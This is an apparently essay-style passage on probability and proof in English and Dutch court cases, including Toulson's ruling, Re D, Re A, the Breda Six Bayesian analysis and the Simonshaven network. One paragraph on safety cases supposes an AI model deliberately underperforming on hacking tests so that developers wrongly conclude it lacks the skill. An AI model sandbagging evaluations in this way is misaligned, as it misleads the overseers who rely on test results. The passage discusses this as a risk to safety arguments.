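Toulson was persuaded in Nulty's case because the cable theory required a series of unlikely physical events, while the only objection to the cigarette theory was that smoking there would have been out of character. There was also some evidence for the cigarette theory. Police had told Nulty that somebody had found a cigarette end near where he was working, and when they asked him for a DNA sample, he said he could have touched it while pushing rubbish aside. Toulson accepted that the trial judge could count this odd answer against Nulty. He gave no weight to a later, inaccurate note in which Nulty blamed the cable, because blaming it was "equally consistent with guilt or innocence", which means it had a likelihood ratio of 1.

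### Can a past event have a 25% chance?

The council's barrister had defended the trial judge's rule by arguing that if there are only two possibilities, the more likely one must have a probability above 50%. If there are more than two, he said, the court should estimate the probability of each and check whether any exceeds 50%.

Toulson called this approach "intrinsically unsound". In paragraph 35 he wrote that, under the civil standard, the case for believing an explanation must be stronger than the case for not believing it. He said that expressing the standard as "50 + % probability" risked "pseudo-mathematics", and that giving a percentage for a past event was "illusory". In paragraph 37 he accepted percentages for future events and for statistics such as smokers' risk of lung cancer, but denied that there can be a "25 per cent chance that something has happened", because either it has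 or it has not. He added that a court can decline to believe something happened without believing that it did not.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who wrote the Understanding Uncertainty post, objected that Toulson had overlooked half of what probability means. Probability can describe unpredictable events, such as when an atom will decay, but in the Bayesian view it can also describe our ignorance of something already settled. For example, the Duchess of Cambridge was pregnant at the time and her baby's sex was already fixed, so by Toulson's reasoning nobody in court could have discussed the probability of a girl.

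It can be reasonable to give a past event the 25% probability that Toulson ruled out. Ward (2016), in *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof*, uses David Kaye's example of someone dealing two cards face down from a shuffled pack. Before the deal, the chance that both will be red is about 25%. Afterwards, either both cards are red or they are not, but anyone who has not seen them should still put the probability at about 25%. A judge who did not see how a fire started is in the same position.

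A more sympathetic reader, also commenting on the post, traced Toulson's remark to *Hotson v East Berkshire Health Authority*, a 1987 case that Toulson cited. In that case, Lord Mackay imagined a worker who might have broken a bone at home or at work. If a court finds it more likely that the accident happened at home, the worker cannot claim compensation for the remaining chance that it happened at work. This is a sensible rule about what follows from a finding, but a judge can still be 75% sure before making one. Toulson went well beyond the rule when he said that no one can properly speak of such a chance.

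Ward's better reason for caution is that a probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. We might give a new coin a 50% chance of landing heads because we know nothing about it, and give the same figure after tossing it thousands of times, but the second figure deserves much more confidence. For this reason Ward, who defends assigning probabilities to past events, still thinks a number cannot usefully express the civil standard.

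The barrister's arithmetic was correct if the list of causes was complete, but it did not prove that the list was complete. Another commenter asked why so many other causes of a fire had been given a probability of zero. Spiegelhalter agreed that Holmes's rule assumes "you have thought of everything", and was surprised that the Court of Appeal had not rejected it for that reason. This criticism is a little unfair, since Toulson quoted Lord Brandon's second reason and told courts to look for gaps. But the parties had agreed on three possible causes, and the appeal judges did not look for a fourth.

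### Re D: turning 55% into 100%

A complete list of alternatives can still lead to the wrong answer. In *D (a Child), Re*, Mostyn (2014) had to decide whether a mother had tried to kill her seriously ill baby in hospital by turning off the oxygen. A local authority, the public body responsible for protecting children, brought the case and had to prove its allegations on the balance of probabilities.

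On 2 July 2013 a nurse saw that the baby was very pale and had dangerously low blood oxygen. When she reached for the oxygen tap, it felt as if it was off. The mother was in the room, and a student nurse had just been checking the equipment. The parties agreed on three possible explanations: the nurse was mistaken about the tap, the student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the mother had turned it off deliberately.

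The local authority's barrister asked Mostyn to decide whether the oxygen was off before deciding who had turned it off. Mostyn objected because of a rule that Lord Hoffmann had stated in an earlier case. Under that rule, the law has only two values, 0 and 1, and there is "no room for a finding that it might have happened". The court treats a fact as certain if it is proved on the balance of probabilities, and otherwise as not having happened.

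Mostyn supposed, purely as an example, that there was a 55% chance that the tap was off. If it was, he supposed a 60% chance that the student nurse had turned it off and a 40% chance that the mother had. The chance that the student nurse did it is then 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, and the chance that the mother did it is 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. Deciding in stages gives a different answer:

| Explanation | Probability if the judge decides in stages | Probability if the judge compares all three at once |
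|---|---|---|
| The tap was never off | 0, after the first finding | 0.45 |
| The student nurse turned it off by accident | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| The mother turned it off deliberately | 0.40 | 0.22 |

A judge who decided in stages would find that the student nurse had turned off the oxygen, although there was only a 33% chance that she had. The first stage would have ruled out the most probable single explanation, that the tap was never off. If we swap the 60% and the 40%, the judge would find that a mother had tried to kill her daughter, again on a probability of 33%. With a 55% chance that the tap was off, the judge would have to be at least 91% sure at the second stage that the mother was responsible before her guilt became more likely than not.

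In his actual decision, Mostyn was only just satisfied that the tap was off, and called his doubts "very real". He thought it unlikely that the mother would have acted during a busy change of nursing shifts, and that it would have been an extraordinary coincidence if she had touched the device just before the student nurse came to check it. He found the case against the mother not proved, and was not satisfied that the student nurse had turned the tap off either.

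Applying Lord Hoffmann's rule to each of these findings would produce the contradiction that the tap was off, but neither of the only two people who could have turned it off had done so. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, suggest that the judge avoid this by converting probabilities into 0 or 1 only at the end, for the question that decides the case. That question was whether the mother had deliberately turned off the oxygen, so Mostyn did not need a separate finding about the tap.

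### Re L and Re A: 10, 45 and 45 per cent

In November 2016 a ten-year-old girl, known in the judgments as S, died at her home in London with decorative netting from her bunk bed around her neck. The police first treated her death as an accident. A post-mortem then found recent genital injuries, and the pathologist thought somebody had probably assaulted and strangled her. The London Borough of Southwark asked the family court for care orders to protect her brothers and sister.

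Mr Justice Francis decided the case in 2017, in a judgment known as *Re L*. He put the probability of suicide at about 10%, an accident at 45% and a deliberate killing at 45%, while warning that these figures were not accurate. Suicide and accident together came to 55%, so the local authority had not proved its case.

The local authority appealed. In *A (Children)*, usually called *Re A*, Lady Justice King (2018) quoted Toulson at length and condemned Francis's "pseudo-mathematical" approach. She held that judges should not estimate percentages and add them up to decide whether a party has met the civil standard. She also held that Francis had relied on the burden of proof before properly examining the evidence.

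King's more serious criticism was that Francis had failed to consider the genital injuries when deciding how S died. Francis thought the pathologist had accepted that a fall might explain them, but King read the transcript differently. A gynaecologist had testified that a fall does not cause this kind of injury, and Francis did not mention this in his judgment. The gynaecologist had also told the other doctors that an accidental death would seem to require two separate accidents, one causing the genital injuries and another involving the netting. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial.

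Francis's addition was correct. If suicide, accident and killing were the only possibilities, a killing was more likely than not only if the probabilities of the other two added up to less than 50%. The problem was that his estimates left out evidence, and avoiding percentages would not have fixed that. His figures put the probability of a killing at 45%. If the missing evidence included the genital injuries, and those injuries were even 1.3 times as probable if somebody killed S as if nobody did, a killing would become more likely than not. If they were five times as probable, the probability of a killing would rise to about 80%.

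Hunt, a statistician, and Mostyn, the judge in *Re D*, defended both sets of calculations. They admitted to "an element of vindicatorship", since King had also criticised Mostyn's arithmetical approach in an earlier case. They mainly argued that using probabilities helps prevent injustice. If a judge gives three explanations probabilities that add up to 100% but are each below 50%, none is more likely than not. A judge who picks the most likely one anyway may take a child from its parents because of something that probably did not happen. Some American scholars accept this risk and would let a claimant whose account is 40% likely beat a defendant whose account is 20% likely. Hunt and Mostyn replied that *The Popi M* requires more.

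They dismissed the charge of pseudo-mathematics with the example of a coin that has landed but is still covered. They did not claim that judges must use Bayes' theorem, or that it is enough by itself. A judge could first look for the best explanation and then check whether it is more probable than all the others combined.

This defends the method well but the decision in *Re L* poorly. Hunt and Mostyn accepted that people could question Francis's figures, but saw no evidence that he had failed to put them in an appropriate context. They did not answer King's point about the injuries. A judge who adds the probabilities correctly won't overlook the 10% chance of suicide, but the addition can't show that the other two figures don't reflect important evidence.

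Their argument about secrecy was stronger. They complained that after *Re A*, judges may still think in probabilities but cannot say in their judgments that they relied on them. The Court of Appeal had objected to this kind of concealment in *R v T*, where the footwear examiner left his calculation out of his report. If Francis had kept his percentages to himself, his readers would not have known that he thought an accident and a killing equally likely.

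### The third trial

A second trial in 2019 ended with a finding that S's mother had killed her during an attempt at female genital mutilation. The Court of Appeal set this aside too. Rejecting the known explanations had not shown that this new one was true. According to the barristers' chambers 4PB, the judge in *Re A (No. 2)* had developed it himself, although no party had argued for it and it had no basis in the evidence.

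Sir Mark Hedley heard the case for a third time in 2020. All the medical experts still regarded sexual assault and homicide as the leading explanation, and none could picture how an accident might have happened. But the police had treated the death as an accident for four days. *A Local Authority v M & F & Ors* (Hayden, 2019) records that they removed the netting without accurately noting how it was attached to the beds. Nobody could now establish whether it would have held S's weight.

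In *London Borough of Southwark v A Family*, Hedley (2020) refused to treat the case as a choice between a killing by the family and a freak accident, though he found it "very tempting", because this would exclude an intruder and any cause that nobody had thought of. The law required him to consider an unknown cause before he could dismiss the alternatives one by one and infer a killing by the family. He drew on the appeal of Angela Cannings, one of the mothers freed after Sally Clark, which established that a death may remain unexplained even when doctors have excluded every known cause.

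Hedley ruled out suicide and thought every other explanation improbable. He weighed the medical evidence against independent reports that this was a loving family with none of the usual risk factors for violence or abuse. He also rejected the claim that the family had conspired to hide the truth. He concluded that the local authority had not proved its case and that he could not say how S died.

Hedley reached the same outcome as in *Re L*, without percentages and after a much fuller review of the evidence, but that does not prove that Francis's estimates were right. Hedley tested his conclusion by imagining the opposite finding, and found that it would be "an affront to my judicial conscience". Readers can follow his reasons, but his reasoning is harder to check than Francis's in one respect, because they cannot tell how close the decision was.

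### An open list and a rounded-up finding

The *Popi M* and *Re D* illustrate two separate mistakes, and correcting one does not correct the other. The first is to treat a list of causes as complete, which gives unknown causes a probability of zero. The remedy is to add an entry for "something else" and ask how probable it would have to be to change the conclusion. The second is to treat a probable finding as certain, which ignores the chance that it is wrong. Reviewers can avoid this by carrying the doubt from each step into the next.

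Both mistakes are easy to make in a safety case. Suppose an AI model fails a set of hacking tasks. The developer rules out faulty software and poor instructions, and concludes that the model lacks the skill. This elimination argument fails if the model was deliberately underperforming and nobody considered that. Even if the list of explanations is complete, the developer may be only 80% sure that the model lacks the skill, and any later step that treats this as settled hides the 20% chance that the model has it.

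Rushby proposes that assessors accept evidence above a threshold and then treat it as a premise. This resembles Lord Hoffmann's rule and carries the same risk. A high threshold reduces the risk at each step, but the civil standard of just over 50% does not. Bloomfield and Rushby's later calculation of confidence in the top claim can make the remaining doubt visible again.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the cause remains unknown. In *The Popi M* the shipowners lost, and in a safety case the developer should lose, because an unexplained test result does not show that a system is safe. In Southwark the burden was on the local authority, so the children stayed with their parents. Hedley knew this could be the wrong decision. If somebody in the family had killed S, he was leaving her younger sister at risk, and the sister was now almost the age at which S had died.

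## The Breda Six: judges examine a Bayesian analysis of a whole case

In *R v Adams*, English judges refused to let juries calculate guilt. Dutch criminal courts have no juries. In 2015, prosecutors gave professional judges a more ambitious calculation that combined the main evidence about a killing in Breda into a single probability. The judges had a second expert review it, as a regulator might with a developer's safety case. They ruled the method too uncertain to use but upheld the convictions.

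### The killing and the confessions

On the morning of 4 July 1993, a cook found a woman dead on the kitchen floor of a Chinese restaurant in Breda, in the south of the Netherlands. Somebody had beaten and strangled her and broken open the gambling machine in the hall. She was the mother of one of the owners and had her own key. That night she had been looking after her grandchildren elsewhere in the town, where her son spoke to her by phone at about 12:30 a.m. *Advies ACAS zaken 045, 046 en 047*, an official advisory report by the Adviescommissie afgesloten strafzaken, sets out the history of the case.

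The police closed the investigation in September. The following March their criminal intelligence unit passed on a tip that named several people, and in April officers arrested three young men and three young women. The women confessed, though one withdrew her confession during the appeal. The men always said they were innocent. In 1995 an appeal court sentenced the men to ten years in prison for the killing, and the women were convicted as accessories.

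In 2012 an advocate general at the Supreme Court, an independent legal adviser to its judges, listed nine reasons to reopen the case. All three women now said they had known nothing about the crime or that their confessions were untrue. Some of the supposed inside knowledge in the confessions had already been public. Two bloodstains at the scene came from the same unknown man, and new tests had found no trace of any of the six. Two witnesses who had spent much of the night within sight of the restaurant had noticed nothing unusual. The Supreme Court relied on their accounts when it sent the case to the court of appeal in The Hague that December.

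### A probability for the whole case

The prosecution asked Frans Alkemade, a climate physicist, to analyse the evidence. In his 80-page report of March 2015, he put the probability that at least one of the six was involved at 99.7%. At the defence's request, the court appointed Henry Prakken, a specialist in legal reasoning and artificial intelligence, to assess the report. Prakken delivered a 41-page review in June.

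That October, prosecutors submitted another report by Alkemade in an appeal about a series of small fires in Oosterland, a town of 2,400 people. A lower court had acquitted the suspect because it considered the two main testimonies unreliable. Alkemade's 79-page analysis gave a probability of at least 99.8% that the suspect was involved in several of the fires. Prakken reviewed this report too, and this time Alkemade replied in writing.

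Prakken (2018) describes both disputes in *A new use case for argumentation support tools*. He took part in them and acknowledges that this may have affected his account.

In both cases Alkemade chose prior odds and multiplied them by a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence. He compared this to a spreadsheet that would show the judges which probabilities they had to estimate and then combine their estimates using Bayes' theorem.

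### Where the numbers came from

Prakken objected that most of the probabilities were not based on data or scientific knowledge. For the women's confessions, Alkemade cited "internationally accepted estimates" without giving a reference. He also used published figures on how often suspects from different ethnic groups confess. Prakken did not dispute those figures but argued that choosing the right ones required knowledge of criminology.

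Figures based on data can also depend on a guess. In Oosterland, Alkemade estimated how likely the suspect was to be best friends with a suspect in a related case if both were innocent. He assumed that about 200 of the town's 2,400 people could have been the suspect's best friend, which gave a probability of 1 in 200. But both men were outsiders with similar lifestyles, so they were more likely than most to become friends. If only 20 people were realistic candidates, the probability would be 1 in 20, and the friendship would be ten times weaker as evidence.

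These examples reflected a dispute about expertise. The Breda evidence included bloodstains, hairs, DNA, the stiffening of the body after death and the reliability of witnesses. Prakken argued that knowing the mathematics of Bayes' theorem, or applying it to the climate, does not qualify someone to estimate probabilities in all these fields. The prosecutor replied that Alkemade had taught Bayesian reasoning to judges and given guest lectures at universities. Prakken answered that people receive such invitations because others already consider them experts, so the lectures did not independently prove expertise.

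In the Oosterland case, Alkemade conceded that he had no expertise in any of the relevant kinds of evidence. He said his report was valuable because it showed the court which questions to answer, not because its final probability was reliable. Prakken asked whether a doctor with a seriously ill patient would ask a climate physicist which tests to run. *Reactie op Alkemades weerwoord* (Meester and Prakken, 2018) adds that the reports were too complex for judges to check every assumption. Alkemade's defence is reasonable if the report is used as a list of questions, but it leaves little reason to believe the 99.8%.

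### Evidence counted as independent

Unless the items of evidence are conditionally independent, each ratio has to allow for the items already counted:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for item 1 × ratio for item 2 given item 1 × ratio for item 3 given items 1 and 2 × …

Statisticians call Alkemade's shorter version "naive Bayes". Prakken noticed that in both cases Alkemade had also used particular items of evidence to choose his priors. Alkemade should then have either accounted for those items in the later ratios or explained why they were independent, but he did neither.

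Small overlaps between pieces of evidence can add up to a large error. A probability of 99.7% means odds of about 332 to 1. If a calculation multiplied ten likelihood ratios and dependence made each of them 60% too high, the correct odds would be only about 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Alkemade had warned about this limitation in the Breda report. He later called his method "linear Bayes" and claimed that it was mathematically equivalent to a Bayesian network. Meester and Prakken correctly replied that a network does not assume that all the evidence is independent, and they suggested he had confused his method with the longer formula above. Two specialists at the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) agreed with Prakken that Alkemade had oversimplified the case and paid too little attention to dependence.

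### Which hypotheses and which evidence

Two of the three women worked in a snack bar next door to the restaurant, and they knew the three suspects named in the police tip. Alkemade estimated the chance of this coincidence at between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 if all six were innocent. He concluded that its likelihood ratio was between 500 and 1,000.

This is correct only if the suspects' guilt would have made the coincidence certain. Alkemade defended that assumption by analogy with a burglar who used a key to enter a house and so must have had the key. In the same way, Alkemade's guilt hypothesis required one or more of the women to have lured the victim to the restaurant.

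Prakken pointed out that the third woman, or somebody else who worked elsewhere, could have lured the victim. Alkemade's guilt hypothesis required only some of the six to be involved, so both snack-bar workers could even be innocent under it. Working next door was therefore not essential to the crime in the way the key was essential to the burglary. If the coincidence had a 10% chance under the guilt hypothesis, its likelihood ratio would be between 50 and 100.

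The hypothesis also did not match the judges' task, which was to reach a verdict on each defendant. Even with a 99.7% probability that at least one was involved, each defendant could still probably be innocent. If exactly one was involved and nothing showed which, each would have about a 17% probability of involvement.

The choice of evidence can change the result too. The informant behind the police tip had accused the same people of several other crimes, but investigators could not confirm that those crimes had happened. An analyst who counts the tip against the suspects also has to decide how much these unconfirmed accusations weaken it.

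### A conclusion drawn too early

In Oosterland, Alkemade estimated that the chance of 15 such fires occurring by coincidence was less than 1 in a million. He concluded that it was unrealistic to think the fires were unrelated. Prakken called this the prosecutor's fallacy, because Alkemade had given only the probability of the fires if they were unrelated. Alkemade also needed to know how probable the rival explanation was.

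Alkemade replied that he had relied on background knowledge about how often serial arsonists are active in the Netherlands. Such knowledge could make the argument valid. If a series like this had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a serial arsonist and a 1 in a million chance of being a coincidence, an arsonist would be about 1,000 times more probable. But Meester and Prakken found no such comparison in that part of his report, so neither the court nor a reviewer could check the argument. Even a valid version would show only that somebody was setting fires, not that the suspect was.

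Alkemade's critics accepted that he did not repeat the fallacy in his final calculation, but they suspected that rejecting coincidence so early had influenced which evidence he selected and what probabilities he gave it. Reviewers also make mistakes, as Prakken did when he claimed that one of Alkemade's probabilities did not follow from the others. He later admitted that it did.

### How experts argue about a model

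Prakken used the two cases to study how people argue about probabilities. A critic can attack a premise, for example by denying that Alkemade was an expert on confessions. A critic can also accept the premise but show that it does not support the conclusion in this case, as Prakken did by pointing out that the two friends were both outsiders. Safety engineers would call either objection a defeater. Finally, a critic can argue for a different conclusion, such as a lower probability. Judges who cannot assess the numbers themselves then have to decide which expert to trust.

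A Bayesian network can show that a node has a probability of 0.8, but it does not record these arguments, including who chose that number, on what basis, and who disagreed. Prakken therefore proposed software in which a user could click on any probability or arrow to see the arguments for and against it. The software would also mark claims that nobody has supported with evidence.

### The ruling of October 2015

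In its ruling of 14 October 2015, the court of appeal in The Hague accepted Alkemade as an expert "for the present procedure". It cited his doctorate in physics, his experience with Bayesian reasoning in other fields, his teaching, and his detailed explanation of his method, but did not say what he was an expert in. Prakken notes that the court listed relevance to the case as one of its criteria for expertise but never explicitly applied that criterion.

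The court then rejected the method as "too uncertain for actual application" in a complex case like this one, and disregarded Alkemade's conclusions. The judges found too little scientific consensus that the method was reliable in complex cases, where findings "cannot always be regarded as independent of each other". They also noted that experts disagreed about which findings to include, how to estimate their probabilities and what expertise this required. The legal philosopher Mackor (2025) translates the main passages of the ruling in *Bayesian modelling of criminal cases as a whole*.

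This largely followed Prakken's review. He defined a reliable method as one that gives similar results when different people apply it to the same case, and he thought different analysts would probably produce very different models of this case. Alkemade did not answer this objection in either case. However, Prakken based the objection on the lack of agreement in the academic literature, not on an experiment in which several analysts modelled the same evidence.

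The court upheld the 1995 convictions in full, mainly because it thought new evidence had confirmed the confessions. The prosecutor had recommended acquitting the men only of stealing money from the gambling machine.

Rejecting the calculation therefore did not help the defendants or make the remaining evidence more reliable. The judges still had to decide how likely the women were to have confessed falsely, and how much it mattered that nobody had found traces of the suspects. They made these judgements without numbers, which avoided false precision but made it harder to see how much weight they gave each item. Prakken noticed that they disregarded only the "conclusions" of Alkemade's report, so they may still have used other parts of it.

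In 2017 an advocate general advised the Supreme Court to quash the ruling because it had not removed the earlier doubts, but the Supreme Court let the ruling stand. In July 2026 an advocate general recommended another hearing. According to BredaVandaag's *Advocaat-generaal* (2026), new forensic research showed that the time of death was much less certain than the courts had believed. NPO Radio 1's *De rechtszaak van de Zes van Breda moet over wegens nieuw DNA-bewijs* (2026) reported that newly discovered DNA traces might have led to an acquittal if the court had known about them.

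Alkemade's calculation also depended on the time of death. A doctor who examined the body at 12:15 had estimated that the woman died four to eight hours earlier, and Alkemade's guilt hypothesis placed the crime after 4:30 in the morning. A hypothesis cannot be more probable than any of its parts, so to be 99.7% sure of the whole hypothesis, he had to be at least 99.7% sure that the crime happened after 4:30.

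### The later Dutch rulings

Other Dutch courts have also refused to rely on Bayesian analyses of whole cases, whichever side submitted them:

| Ruling | Who wanted to use the analysis | Its conclusion | The court's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breda Six, October 2015 | Prosecution | 99.7% that at least one suspect was involved | Disregarded the conclusions |
| Zeeland-West-Brabant, May 2016 | Defence | Defendant probably innocent | Disregarded the reports |
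| Oosterland appeal, November 2016 | Prosecution | At least 99.8% that the suspect was involved in several fires | Disregarded the report |
| 's-Hertogenbosch, May 2017 | Prosecution | None reported | Refused to appoint Alkemade as an expert |
| 's-Hertogenbosch, February 2018, appeal in the second case | Defence | 98.3% that the defendant was innocent | Disregarded the reports |

In Oosterland, the court said only that it had taken Prakken's objections into account. It convicted the suspect of seven fires and acquitted him of nine. Alkemade's figure could not have determined those verdicts, because it did not show which fires the suspect was involved in.

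Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, wrote the defence reports. The district court said in 2016 that his result depended heavily on how he had selected and assessed the evidence, and that it would have made different choices. It accepted that the method might help judges find the truth if they used it correctly. But it held that whether a charge is proved "is not a question that lends itself to probability theory". Stevens and Meester agree that Derksen had taken over the judges' role and that a Bayesian analysis might help judges assess evidence.

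The 2018 appeal court gave more reasons, some of them weak. It said that the Bayesian method assumes all evidence is independent, which is true of naive Bayes but not of Bayesian networks. It also objected that numbers create an appearance of objectivity and that nobody can test a subjective prior objectively. Yet the court relied on a DNA report that gave a match probability below 1 in a billion. Prakken (2020) points out in *Rechters en Raadsheren over Bayes* that the judges concluded from this that the defendant's DNA was on the victim's neck. Strictly speaking, this was the prosecutor's fallacy, because they said nothing about the prior probability that the DNA was his.

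Mackor thinks the courts reached the right results but often for the wrong reason. Forensic scientists broadly accept Bayesian reasoning about individual items of evidence, but the problem arises when one expert selects and evaluates all the evidence in a case. In November 2020, the court in 's-Hertogenbosch accepted the NFI's Bayesian assessment of forensic evidence and said that only the use of Bayesian analysis for whole cases was in dispute. Prosecutors may still submit reports on whole cases, even though courts have so far disregarded them.

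The Supreme Court has given no guidance on the method. Defence lawyers challenged a psychologist's use of it in 2020 and forensic experts' use of it in 2021. The court dismissed both challenges under a rule that lets it reject complaints without detailed reasons. Its adviser in the first case said the method's reliability was a factual matter for the trial court. Mackor answers that this may be true of how an expert applied a method in one case, but that whether the method suits a whole class of questions is a more general issue that the Supreme Court could help settle.

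### Who should supply the prior?

Mackor's main objection to whole-case reports would apply even if the calculations were better. Nobody understands every kind of evidence in the file, as an expert writing such a report would need to. Even an expert who did would be deciding the case for the judges, because the result depends on which evidence and hypotheses the expert selects.

She proposes that judges first reach a provisional view in the usual way. They would then build a Bayesian network in private with help from a forensic adviser and compare its result with their view. If the two differed greatly, they would check both for mistakes. Judges could enter ranges such as 10 to 100 instead of exact figures. She considers the discussion needed to draw the network more valuable than the final number, because the judges would have to ask, for instance, whether two witnesses had spoken to each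 other.

The proposal keeps the decision with the judges, but it is untested. Mackor acknowledges that judges may lack the time or skill to build a network, and that the adviser may influence them too much. A judge who has reached a provisional view might adjust the numbers until they match it.

*In defence of subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026), a reply in the same journal, argues for a strict division of labour in which experts report likelihood ratios for their own findings and the court chooses the prior odds, because only the court knows the whole case. The paper treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, so judges do not need a database to choose one. Saying that a suspect has a 10% chance of being guilty means finding guilt as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones.

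Their burglary example shows why the division matters. If the police found the suspect near the scene soon afterwards and he had no alibi, a judge might start with a probability of 1 in 100. If they found him only through a national DNA database, the judge should start much lower. The same DNA match could then be near-conclusive against the first suspect and weak against the second, so an expert who hid either starting probability inside the report would have largely decided the issue.

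Bozza and colleagues say that stating priors openly lets the parties challenge them and lets judges test whether other values would change the result. This is a good answer to the complaint that priors are arbitrary. But they also say that a prior only needs to be coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability, and not objectively true. This standard does not answer Prakken's criticism of Alkemade, whose probabilities could all have been coherent and still badly wrong.

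They are also more open than Mackor to experts using Bayesian networks for whole cases. Such a network needs priors and probabilities from outside any one expert's field, so it is hard to reconcile with their division of labour unless the court supplies or approves those numbers.

### When the evidence is a rare event

A strict division can also mislead judges when the evidence is very unusual. Mackor and Prakken's *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events* discusses a Dutch couple who had 56 car-park collisions in 74 months. Prosecutors accused them of causing the collisions to defraud insurers, while the couple said they were bad drivers.

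An NFI expert compared two hypotheses. The first was that the couple had a normal risk of accidents and many of the collisions had a systematic cause. The second was that they had an extremely high risk and every collision was an accident. She reported a likelihood ratio of more than a million in favour of the first.

The calculation was correct, but the first hypothesis contained a hidden assumption that the couple had deliberately caused exactly 56 collisions. If they had, the records would almost certainly show 56 collisions. But very few people would deliberately cause so many, so the assumption also made the prior odds extremely low. The report didn't mention this when it told the judges to combine the ratio with the prior odds.

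An invented example shows how an expert's presentation of the evidence can mislead a judge. Suppose that 1 couple in 10 million would stage 56 collisions, and 1 in 50 million would have 56 by accident. The expert could report a likelihood ratio of 50 million and leave the court to work out the prior odds of 1 to 10 million. Or she could say that both explanations account for the collisions equally well, but staging is five times as common. Either way, the posterior odds are 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83% if there are no other explanations. But a judge who hears only "50 million" may think the couple are almost certainly guilty. As in Sally Clark's case, the judge has to compare two rare explanations.

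Mackor and Prakken recommend the second presentation, which requires the expert to say something about the prior. In *Over voor juristen (on)begrijpelijke rapportages door deskundigen* (2026), they explain how the expert could do this while respecting the court's role. The "initial" prior comes before anyone considers the other evidence, and an expert with suitable statistics may be able to estimate it. The "ultimate" prior also takes into account all the other evidence in the case, such as witness statements, and only the court can assess that.

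The expert's two hypotheses also left out other explanations. The couple might have been ordinary drivers with very bad luck, or bad drivers who staged some of the collisions. Unless there is a reason to exclude such explanations, the odds between the two hypotheses cannot give a probability of guilt. Mackor and Prakken think experts should preferably avoid comparing two hypotheses that don't cover all the possibilities, or at least warn the court that others exist.

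The trial court convicted the couple, citing both the NFI report and an insurers' study from another case. The reasoning in that study, that 15 collisions in nine years were so unlikely to be a coincidence that they must have another cause, is the prosecutor's fallacy. The conviction may still be right, because witnesses described the same method in every collision and thought it looked deliberate. An appeal court convicted the couple again, and in June 2026 their case was before the Supreme Court. Mackor and Prakken call their advice on presentation tentative because researchers still have to test which wording judges understand best.

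## The Simonshaven killing: one case modelled by several methods

Henry Prakken argued in the Breda case that different analysts would probably build very different models of the same evidence, but nobody had tested this. In 2015 he and other scholars picked a Dutch killing that had already gone through two courts, and over the next few years they published six analyses of it. *Editors' Review and Introduction* (Prakken, Bex and Mackor, 2020) sorts the methods into three families. Some trace each inference from the evidence, as a Wigmore chart does; some calculate probabilities; and some compare complete scenarios of what happened. Several of the analyses combine these methods.

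The analysts asked whether the appeal court had justified its verdict. They worked from translated rulings and lawyers' arguments, without the full case file, so they did not try to establish who was guilty. The trial court and the appeal court had both convicted the suspect, but three of the six analyses would not support a conviction.

### The killing and the two rulings

On the evening of 11 August 2009, a woman died on a woodland path near Simonshaven, a village close to Rotterdam. Somebody had crushed her skull with a heavy object and squeezed her neck. The studies use the pseudonyms Jenny Lourens for her and Ed for her husband. The couple had separated a few months earlier. Ed said they were out walking when a man jumped from the bushes and attacked them. When Ed got up, he said, Jenny was lying beside him.

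*Case study document Simonshaven*, by Bex, Jellema and colleagues, translates the courts' reasoning. The evidence against Ed was circumstantial. There was gunshot residue on his hands and trousers and on Jenny's skull, and the marks on her face fitted blows from a pistol. Her blood had spattered his shoe. Relatives said that he had owned guns and had threatened to kill her if she left him. Three cigarette ends with his DNA lay close together near the body. He rang his daughter-in-law four times, but about 40 minutes passed before anyone called the emergency services. The police never found a gun, but a witness had seen a car at a nearby pumping station, where the current could have carried a gun away.

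A trial court convicted Ed of manslaughter in 2012. New evidence then made his story more believable. Another man, whom the studies call Perry, had killed three women in the area. In his home, police found a map with a spot marked in these woods, and near that spot they found a pit where somebody could have hidden. But they found no trace of Perry at the scene, and he did not fit Ed's description of a stocky attacker. The appeal court convicted Ed again. It thought Perry's involvement unlikely and counted Ed's refusal to explain the residue, the cigarettes and the delay as support for its conclusion.

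### A network built from standard parts

In *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018) wanted to show that a small team could model a complex case quickly. Four people built the network in about 25 hours in total. Each drafted a version alone before they agreed on a common one. They used "idioms", small patterns of nodes and arrows that recur in many cases.

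The most common idiom separates a fact from the credibility of whoever reports it. Arrows run from the fact and the source's credibility to the report. If the source is credible, the report has a likelihood ratio of 99. If not, the ratio is 1 and the report is worthless. Fenton and colleagues gave passing witnesses a 90% chance of being credible and Ed's associates 30%. If a source who is not credible is equally likely to say yes or no, the 10% chance that a passing witness is not credible cuts the ratio from 99 to about 16. The ratio for an associate's report is less than 2.

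Another idiom links causes to consequences. If Ed owned a gun, it is more likely that he used one in the killing, which makes it more likely that he threw one away at the pumping station. Each of these three claims has its own report and credibility node.

A third pattern concerns motive and opportunity. Ed was certainly at the scene, so the question was how many other people were in the wood. Before considering anything else, the team treated everybody there as equally likely to be the killer. With 100 people the chance for any one of them is 1%, and with 20 it is 5%. The team didn't know the number, so they gave probabilities to several possibilities, and they also required a motive and the physical ability to kill. Ed's prior probability of guilt came out at just over 1%. It then changed as they added the evidence:

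| Evidence added | Probability that Ed killed Jenny |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Motive and physical ability | 21% |
| Associates' reports that he owned a gun; car seen at the pumping station | 53% |
| Gunshot residue and a matching type of gun | 93% |
| Witness saw the couple in their car when Ed said they were walking | 96% |
| Police handled the scene badly and found nobody in the bushes | 80% |
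| Evidence pointing to Perry | 46% |
| Perry does not fit Ed's description of the attacker | 74% |

Fenton and colleagues took 95% as the threshold for a conviction, so 74% would mean an acquittal. The last step in the table more than triples the odds of guilt, and it depends on how accurately an injured man described a stranger. If the forensic evidence had no credibility, the probability of guilt would fall to about 18%.

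### How far the 74% can move

The network contains 99 probabilities, most of them the team's own judgement. To test the result, the team changed them one at a time. Only seven could raise the probability of guilt above 95%, and only two could raise it above 99%. Most of these changes would have to be large. For example, the team had assumed a 50% chance that the police would miss Perry if he was there and they handled the scene badly. That figure would have to fall to about 8%.

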